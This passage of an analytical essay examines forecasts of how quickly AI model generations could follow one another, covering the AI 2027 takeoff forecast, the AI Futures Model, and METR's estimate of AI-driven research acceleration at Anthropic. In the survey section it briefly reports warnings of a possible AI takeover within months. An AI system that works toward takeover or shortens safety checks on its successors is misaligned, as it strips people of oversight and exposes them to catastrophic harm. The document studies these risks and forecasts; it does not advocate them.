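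The step to 250 depends on even less evidence. Eight current or former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster their company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best rather than average. Their median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times when counting only skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by 3.25 twice, for a gain of about 10 times, assuming the same scale continues above the best humans.

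The human-only times are just as sensitive. The 19 years come from assuming that people need 10 years of research to build an AI equal to a median researcher and 5 more to build a superhuman one, which increases total research by half. The next gap is twice as large on the forecast's scale, so total research has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34. If the step from median to superhuman took 10 years instead of 5, the next gap would need 60 years of human-only research, and its calendar time would rise from under four months to about eleven.

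The 5-year figure implies that the returns to research, r, are about 4, much higher than Davidson's median of 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that his estimates rely too heavily on how little compute new algorithms need to reproduce old results, and so miss the new capabilities they make possible. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. This is a reasonable objection to efficiency data, but it doesn't give a figure for r.

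*Takeoff Forecast* also assumes that companies can use better algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AIs. If retraining doubled the length of the takeoff, as in the gradual case of Davidson's model, the story's nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become eighteen. But the forecast leaves out growth in chips, which would shorten the gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this omission as a limitation, along with not modeling uncertainty in the multipliers.

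*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the human-only estimates and gets well over a century of work, nearly all of it after coding is automated. By Amdahl's law, any part of that work that didn't speed up would limit the overall speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the AI could make the slow part matter less. If running experiments took half of researchers' time and never got faster, a company could still more than double its pace by choosing much more valuable experiments. This gets around the simple form of Amdahl's law only if far better experiments exist and an AI can learn to choose them, and at a multiplier of 250, most of the forecast depends on those two conditions.

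Other forecasters given the same questions expected longer gaps. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the first gap at 0.55 years, and three of them put the second at one year, compared with 0.3 years for each in the authors' simulation. The authors' 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### How the scenario compares with events

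In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because nearly half of the 15 predictions concerned chips and would otherwise have dominated the result. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse indicator.

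At 65% of the pace, the takeoff that takes all of 2027 in the story would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower growth in chips and staff would push it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If every gap stretched equally, the two-month gaps between agents would become three months and the six-month gap about nine. But the 65% figure is based on 2025, when AI was speeding up research very little, so it is weak evidence about gaps that depend on AI making research 4 or 50 times faster.

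The speedup of research from AI, the prediction most relevant to those gaps, was behind schedule. A METR trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down, but its results came out after the scenario. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its estimate of the speedup for early 2025 had been too high. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule in February, and the graders later told the blog Second Thoughts that it had moved further ahead.

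The story was more accurate about how companies make models. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite outside guesses that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were continuations of one base model, which fits the story's remark that training never quite finishes. They also note that releases had become more frequent. They put the leading American companies zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the story. A company with such a short lead would find it harder to keep its best model to itself for half a year, as OpenBrain does in the story.

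Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have since changed mainly in when the takeoff starts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because its estimate of how much AI would help before then was lower. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and he still expected superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years. Both still thought decades' worth of progress could follow within a year or two of coding being automated.

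### What a single storyline can show

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an August episode of a podcast about AI safety, Lifland explains how the team chose its dates. The timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland finished the takeoff forecast late in the project. It helped the team space the milestones, but they made few changes because a takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting a lot of the story. The close match between the formula and the story's dates is therefore only weak support for either.

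Lifland also describes a problem with writing down the most likely event at every step. If something disruptive has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who asks every month what is most likely will always leave it out, yet it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. The same problem affects the intervals between models. OpenBrain's models arrive without any failed training run, long safety pause or cancelled release, although each real company has a fair chance of at least one. OpenAI had two pauses and a cancelled release between August and October 2026. Intervals in such a story are likely to be too regular, and often too short.

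The team tried to correct for this by including some surprises, though Lifland thinks they probably included too few. They also wrote that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. At those speeds, a two-month gap between agents could last anywhere from 12 days to 10 months.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the accuracy of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), but lists several dates that were well off. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. An error of a year or two matters little in a forecast of what will happen by 2026, but it is many times longer than most of the gaps in *AI 2027*.

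A storyline is still useful for finding contradictions. It has to specify which model exists in March and which in September, so readers can ask when the company trained each one. That question reveals the problem with Agent-3, and it would never arise from a probability distribution over growth rates.

### Other scenarios and their intervals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed an earlier version of the idea in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, with bigger training runs and better algorithms contributing equally. At that rate, a new generation, defined as a hundredfold gain, would take two years. He thought automated researchers might fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or at least five tenfold gains, into a year or less. That would bring a new generation at least every five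 months. He did not work out a month-by-month sequence of models, so he did not have to explain how the company would fit training into those intervals.

Deliberate slowdowns make the interval between model generations depend on politics. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain slows down a little and switches to a safer way of building AI, but its lead over China gives it only a few months to do so. Lifland says the team also tried to write a version that ended well even if two or three months were not enough to make AI safe, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. The same group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, centres on a deliberate slowdown. If governments enforced one, research speed would be a poor guide to when the next model would arrive.

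Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject a rapid succession of model generations on economic grounds. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, the argument is that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, and would soon fall below 1 even if it started higher. Erdil and Barnett expect software efficiency to improve less than tenfold in a software-only explosion. If each generation is a tenfold gain, that is less than one generation, whereas OpenBrain gets through two new models between September and the end of 2027. Erdil and Barnett also think AI research may be among the later jobs to be automated, because it needs a wide range of skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to be automated early, because companies have strong incentives and plenty of data.

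In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how much fast releases would matter. They separate inventing better methods from building products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect that last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. On their account, a company could replace its best model every few weeks while most of its customers were still learning to use one from several generations earlier.

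## Simulation forecasts and expert panels

A simulation repeats the same calculation many times with different inputs to produce a range of outcomes, whereas a scenario follows one course of events. In December 2025, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The group uses it to forecast when AI will reach certain abilities, so estimating the time between model generations takes a further calculation.

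### Earlier simulations

Two earlier models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE, estimate the effective compute needed to train an AI with human abilities by comparing it with the computation a human brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra added algorithmic progress to it and got a median forecast of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution.

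Davidson and Epoch AI also account for the help AI gives to research before it can do all of it. They split research on AI software and chips into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate a fifth. If it takes a thousand times more, companies would get there in about two years without any help from AI, at the 30-fold yearly growth calculated earlier from recent trends. But AI takes over more tasks during that time, which speeds up software progress. This raises effective compute and automates still more tasks. In both models, each software gain makes the next one harder to find, so the feedback can also fade.

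With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034 with its median settings. AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that these models describe the period after full automation well. The time between AI generations might change most during that period.

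### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model sets its target using benchmark trends instead of comparisons with the human brain. In all three stages, it uses the same equations and measures a company's progress in effective compute, which increases with both larger training runs and better algorithms. AI's skill at coding and research depends on how much effective compute the company has reached.

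The first stage ends with the automated coder. In the December version, the authors guessed how long a coding task AI would have to complete before a company could do without human programmers, then used METR's measurements of task length to estimate the effective compute needed. The date depends on how quickly chips, staff and AI's own help with coding raise effective compute. The authors also assumed that each doubling of task length needs less progress than the last, because a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite limit on task length. If each doubling instead needs the same progress, and Kokotajlo's other settings are unchanged, the forecast for the automated coder moves back five years, to 2034.

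The second stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The three authors who published settings in August 2026 estimated that a company's best researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as its median researcher. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best one. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it finishes automating coding, and longer if the company has too few chips to run the experiments its automated coders can write.

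In the third stage, AI does all the research. Faster coding now helps little because experiments have to wait for chips, so whether progress accelerates depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. AI Futures Project measures this with a ratio, b, which is the time each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, if only taste improves. It plays the same role as q in the growth models. With Lifland's median settings, b is 1.2, so a doubling that takes 100 days is followed by doublings of 120 and 144 days. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 66% as long as the last, which gives 100, 66 and 44 days. The doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as steeply as in the old model. The supply of chips also keeps growing in the new model, so progress is faster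 than b alone would imply.

Each simulation draws its parameters at random from ranges the authors chose. Some draws are linked, so if AI improves quickly at coding in a simulation, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste. This makes early automation and a fast takeoff likely to occur together. According to AI Futures Project, only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A wide spread of outcomes therefore reflects how unsure the authors are about their inputs, but doesn't account for mistakes in the equations.

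### Training runs in the model

Until August 2026, the model left out the time it takes to retrain a system with new algorithms. That month, AI Futures Project added a simulation of the leading company's training run, so software improvements now take effect only after training. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Co-author Brendan Halstead suspected the model still left out other steps that can't overlap, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

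The model still produces a continuous curve and a date for each milestone, without separate generations, launches, version numbers or release lags. The August version measures the curve in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It starts from a score of 161 and a growth rate of 15 points a year, on the assumption that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. A reader who decides how many points make a generation can then read the time between generations off the curve.

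### Forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026

The table shows when each author expected the automated coder to arrive, after adjusting the model's output by judgement. Ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

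With Lifland's settings, the December model had itself moved the forecast for a superhuman coder about five years later. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it fully automates coding, one to counting the chips that experiments need, one to slower projected growth in chips and staff, and one to other parameter changes. About three of the five years therefore came from changes to how the model works.

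In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier because AI's coding ability had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the task length that an automated coder must handle from three years of human work to one. With a four-month doubling time, this change brings his forecast for an automated coder about six months earlier.

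For August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 index points. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20:

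log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 = 21 months, or May 2028

If the uplift were only 1.2, the upper end of what a METR study measured, the same calculation would give spring 2029. A doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, would give November 2027. All three methods produced similar dates, which the authors found mildly encouraging, though they acknowledged they might have chosen parameters that confirmed what they already believed.

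### How METR's finding became a forecast for 2027

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the gain. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7 times. METR's figures give the same result, since it measured 1.9 times the old pace on Anthropic's index and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives 1.2 to 2.6.

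Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs chips. Under the square-root rule that Davidson and Houlden used, employees who are 1.7 times as productive raise research input only 1.3-fold. Three months earlier, a pace this fast by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

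To compare this with *AI 2027*, the team reproduced the scenario's trend in their model. The reproduced trend reaches 1.7 around April 2027, five months after METR's report, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The multipliers in the scenario itself imply a lead over the scenario of only about two months. Algorithms supply about half of its progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 needs a research multiplier of about 2.4, which OpenBrain passes in January 2027. Training time probably explains the difference between the two estimates, since 凤凰网 explains that an improvement has to go into the next training run before it shows up in a model's abilities. The lead is therefore between two and five months, depending on how quickly better algorithms reach a finished model.

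In August, the team thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and AI's speed-up of research was one of the measures furthest behind. They now think this speed-up is ahead of the scenario, mainly because of one outside report about one company.

The forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive used only the model's simulations in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Several simpler extrapolations were also tried.

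| Method | Median date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

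Davidson's toy model, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain a takeoff, also points to 2027. All six authors, including Romeo Dean, Thomas Larsen and Lukas Finnveden, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though in August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029 and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but OpenAI had already done so twice since July.

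The paper's case for reaching the milestone in 2027 requires only that the recent pace continue in a straight line. A stronger feedback loop would bring the date forward. But the methods are not independent, since most use data from Anthropic, and two use ratings by its staff or its own model of how much AI helps.

The earliest date is the least secure. The filter keeps only the simulations closest to METR's figure, and these were rare even with Kokotajlo's settings, so the February median comes from the model's extreme cases. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Halstead had cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks that graders can check, but most research decisions are harder to grade. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2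 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because this requirement implies slower growth since then. The model gave the observed pace less than a 4% chance, so its equations may also be wrong. The team looked into this and reached no strong conclusions.

### Converting the pace into intervals

Globaia summarises the forecast for 2027 in years of progress at the rate of 2024 to mid-2025. Progress in 2027 would equal about two years at that rate if the present pace holds, and four to five years if each gain speeds up the next, with a small chance of much more. A 24-point generation equals about 19 months at the same rate.

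| Progress made in 2027 | Generations in the year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years' worth | 1.25 | 10 months |
| 4 years' worth | 2.5 | 5 months |
| 5 years' worth | 3.1 | 4 months |

The average doesn't show how the pace changes within the year. For illustration, if the pace started 2027 at twice the old rate and grew exponentially, it would have to reach about 8.5 times the old rate by December for the year to bring 4.5 years' worth of progress. The first 24-point gain would take 6.4 months, the second 3.6 months and the third 2.5 months.

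The third interval is shorter than the three months the largest pretraining runs have usually taken. To release models that often, a company could shorten its runs or get more of the gain from post-training. It could also keep launching models every five months and make each one much stronger. At December's pace, five months would bring a gain of more than 50 points, over twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

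Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, expects each stronger model to bring the next one sooner, which would leave less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. So far, faster progress has barely shortened the time between Anthropic's whole-number versions and has mostly made each one a bigger improvement.

### Surveys and individual forecasters

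Surveys give much later dates, partly because they cover much broader abilities. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The two questions describe similar worlds, so the 69-year gap shows how much the wording matters. When AI Futures Project published its model, a combination of forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 50%.

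In March 2026, Tetlock (2026) and co-authors from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities published a survey about the American economy, covering academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records, and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% that official and private forecasters typically project for the medium run. That growth forecast fits poorly with AI automating all white-collar work before 2028. It is weak evidence about the time between models, because companies could release stronger models every few months while the economy took years to use them. The survey also came out eight months before METR's report.

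Opinion close to the field has moved quickly. In August 2025, METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". By November 2026, Mother Jones was quoting Cotra's view that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover in 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

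Both are warnings about what could happen, and neither specifies an interval between model generations. Only two three-month pretraining runs fit one after another in six months, and four in a year. If AI became that dangerous so soon, each generation would have to bring a very large gain, or companies would have to improve their models mostly without long runs. Mother Jones notes that even people worried about AI takeover mostly think such risks are a few years away.

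thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar speeds. He also thinks some have now gone too far. In his view, small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically, so a good plan has to work whether the critical events come in 2027 or later.

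Lifland had earlier added time for problems that his model leaves out, including a shortage of data. Transformer identifies a similar weakness in forecasts of a takeoff in under a year. These forecasts assume that within months AI could make its own training data and develop a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's, but learning well from few examples may need methods that nobody has found yet.

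### One jump or a feedback loop

Interpretations of the METR data that predict slower progress start from the same sharp rise in Anthropic's scores. Globaia reports that Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, writing in the publication Scheme, think a one-time jump fits the data as well as a feedback loop does. If one bigger training run caused the jump and AI's real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027. With no other source of extra speed, a 24-point generation would take 13 to 16 months. Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, but several causes could each have raised the scores once, such as a larger model followed by more reinforcement learning.

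OpenAI's data gives some support to the slower reading. Mother Jones reports that in November OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. If that holds for other companies, the typical interval between model generations has shortened much less than Anthropic's figures suggest. Alternatively, Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research.

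In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argued in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. In their framework, feedback multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − strength), so Naam's range gives a lasting speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25 times. A lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would need a strength of about 0.41. But even if the loop is weak, a company can go faster for a while as its staff learn to use better tools, so a speed-up in 2026 could fit both views without settling whether it will last into 2027.

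Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. On this view, the intervals between model generations stay short only while spending keeps rising. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI recently became good at, where a system that never tires can work through many neglected but reachable results. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours in 2026. If research skill arrives as suddenly, forecasters could learn little about the next few intervals from past rates of progress.

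### Which uncertainty matters most

The definition of a generation affects the interval between generations more than any disagreement among the forecasters does. The next table gives the months per generation at several multiples of the old rate of 15 points a year. The first three columns cover METR's range, and the last is the middle of the forecast in which progress compounds during 2027.

| Gain that counts as a generation | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 times | 4.5 times |
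|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 points (GPT-4 to GPT-5) | 14.8 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| 16 points (GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra) | 9.8 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 points (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Defining a generation as a gain of 4 points instead of 24 makes the interval between generations six times shorter. Moving from one end of METR's range to the other makes it 2.3 times shorter, as does going from a steady pace of 2 to an average of 4.5. These two effects are smaller, but unlike the definition, they concern what will actually happen. The forecast also depends on whether the model assumes that each gain speeds up the next, which determines whether the intervals keep shrinking after 2027.

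The choice of parameters affects when short intervals would begin much more than how short they would become. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same equations, but their forecasts for the automated coder were more than two years apart, and the upper end of Lifland's range was 40 years later than Kokotajlo's. In the November results, the choice of method also moved the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, a shift longer than any interval in the table.

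## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely heavily on METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic. METR made this estimate after 11 weeks of access to data that outsiders rarely see. AI companies also publish figures about their own research, and METR has run experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers. Some of this other evidence suggests much slower progress.

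### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, as well as benchmark scores for internal models and Anthropic's forecasts for future ones, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of METR's report. They also held about 15 interviews. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

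The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased ones, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval does not account for uncertainty about analysis choices, such as where the trend line may bend and which models to include. Across different choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

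METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) presents these numbers as the limits of the possible range, and thezvi calls them a confidence interval. METR's wording is looser than either, since it gave no probability that the true figure lies between them. Its judgement also reflects doubts that the index can't measure, such as whether Anthropic has sped up as much on broad, poorly defined work.

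The estimate depends on the comparison period. METR says Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's index normally rose 18 points a year, rather than the 15 a year it gained before October 2025, the speed-up would be 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times the old pace. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is behind can use methods others have shown to work, so it may move faster without shortening the wait for the next advance at the frontier. A 24-point generation takes about 14 months at 1.4 times the old pace, compared with 10 months at 1.9 times.

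### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR bases its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up partly on ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but it had also done so before October 2025. Rodriguez reports that METR also considered a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

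METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since then. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more.

An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out a possible explanation. Several ordinary improvements in a row could look like a lasting change in pace, and METR lists causes other than AI among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. Naam reports that the economists Imas and Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. That could be true even if training compute grew at its usual rate, because a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff. But some of the extra spending may have paid for AI agents to do research,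 and that part would count as a contribution from AI.

Outsiders can't easily judge the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the results, and those at METR disagreed among themselves.

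METR also found no sign that limits on algorithms, chips for training or experiments, or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks too. How soon a bottleneck appears will affect the intervals between future model generations, since the present pace could continue for years or slow down within a year.

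### Bigger steps or more frequent ones

The pace METR measured does not by itself give an interval between models. It can be split into two parts:

points gained a year = average points gained per model × models a year

If the pace doubles, either part could have grown, and Anthropic's release dates show which one did. The table includes only models that were Anthropic's strongest at release, so it leaves out cheaper lines and Opus 5.5, which only tied for the highest score.

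| Period | New strongest models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6 | 14 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 7 | 8 weeks |

Anthropic released a new strongest model about 1.65 times as often in the later period. If its pace of improvement rose 1.9-fold, the average gain per model rose only about 15%, so most of the acceleration came from more frequent releases.

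Since Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, though, the gaps between record-setting models have barely changed, while the gains have roughly doubled. The next three record-setting models arrived an average of 62 days apart and raised the record on Epoch AI's index by 7.7 points. The three after that, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, arrived an average of 55 days apart and raised it by 16.3 points. Part of the later gain came from selling a larger and more expensive class of model, and Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index just before it scored Fable 5.2. With only three models in each group, one unusually high score also has a large effect.

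Whole-number versions still come 14 to 15 months apart, but the steps between them have more clearly grown. At the rates METR measured, Anthropic's index would have risen about 19 points between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, and about 28 between Opus 4 and Opus 5.

Updates could become even more frequent. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models at shorter intervals than it released its record-setting public models, though some of the three may share a base model.

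### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Whether the speed-up is 1.7 or 2 therefore affects what Anthropic has committed to do.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said then that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. The system card for Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

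The change in a company's research pace over the past two years can differ from the speedup due to AI. If good ideas are getting harder to find, research without AI would have slowed down, so AI could have doubled the speed of research even though the measured pace rose less than twofold. The measured rise could also overstate AI's effect, since a company that hired well or found new data would have sped up somewhat without AI.

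METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold of 2, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The part that METR attributes to AI is about 1.7, which is below the threshold. But according to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that Anthropic had probably already passed the point of "dramatic acceleration".

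In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. For the August report, METR had access to a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

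Anthropic's other regular measure is its R&D Automation Index, which it builds from Slack messages and other internal records. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures, but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks.

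The automation index can't be converted directly into a research speed, but Amdahl's law gives a limit. If the 26% of the work that Claude does took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). That is less than METR's estimate of AI's contribution, so most of the speed-up would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. The calculation treats the 26% as a share of working time, which may not be how the index weighs tasks.

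Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

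A 52-fold gain on a test does not mean that Anthropic could train its next model 52 times as fast. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code companies use for their largest training runs, so an AI has less left to remove. Such gains can also run out quickly, as they did when METR used agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model.

### Why faster employees don't make an equally faster company

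Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured for the whole company. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The Indian Express gives this as the average answer, but Infobae describes it as the upper end. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that figure. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

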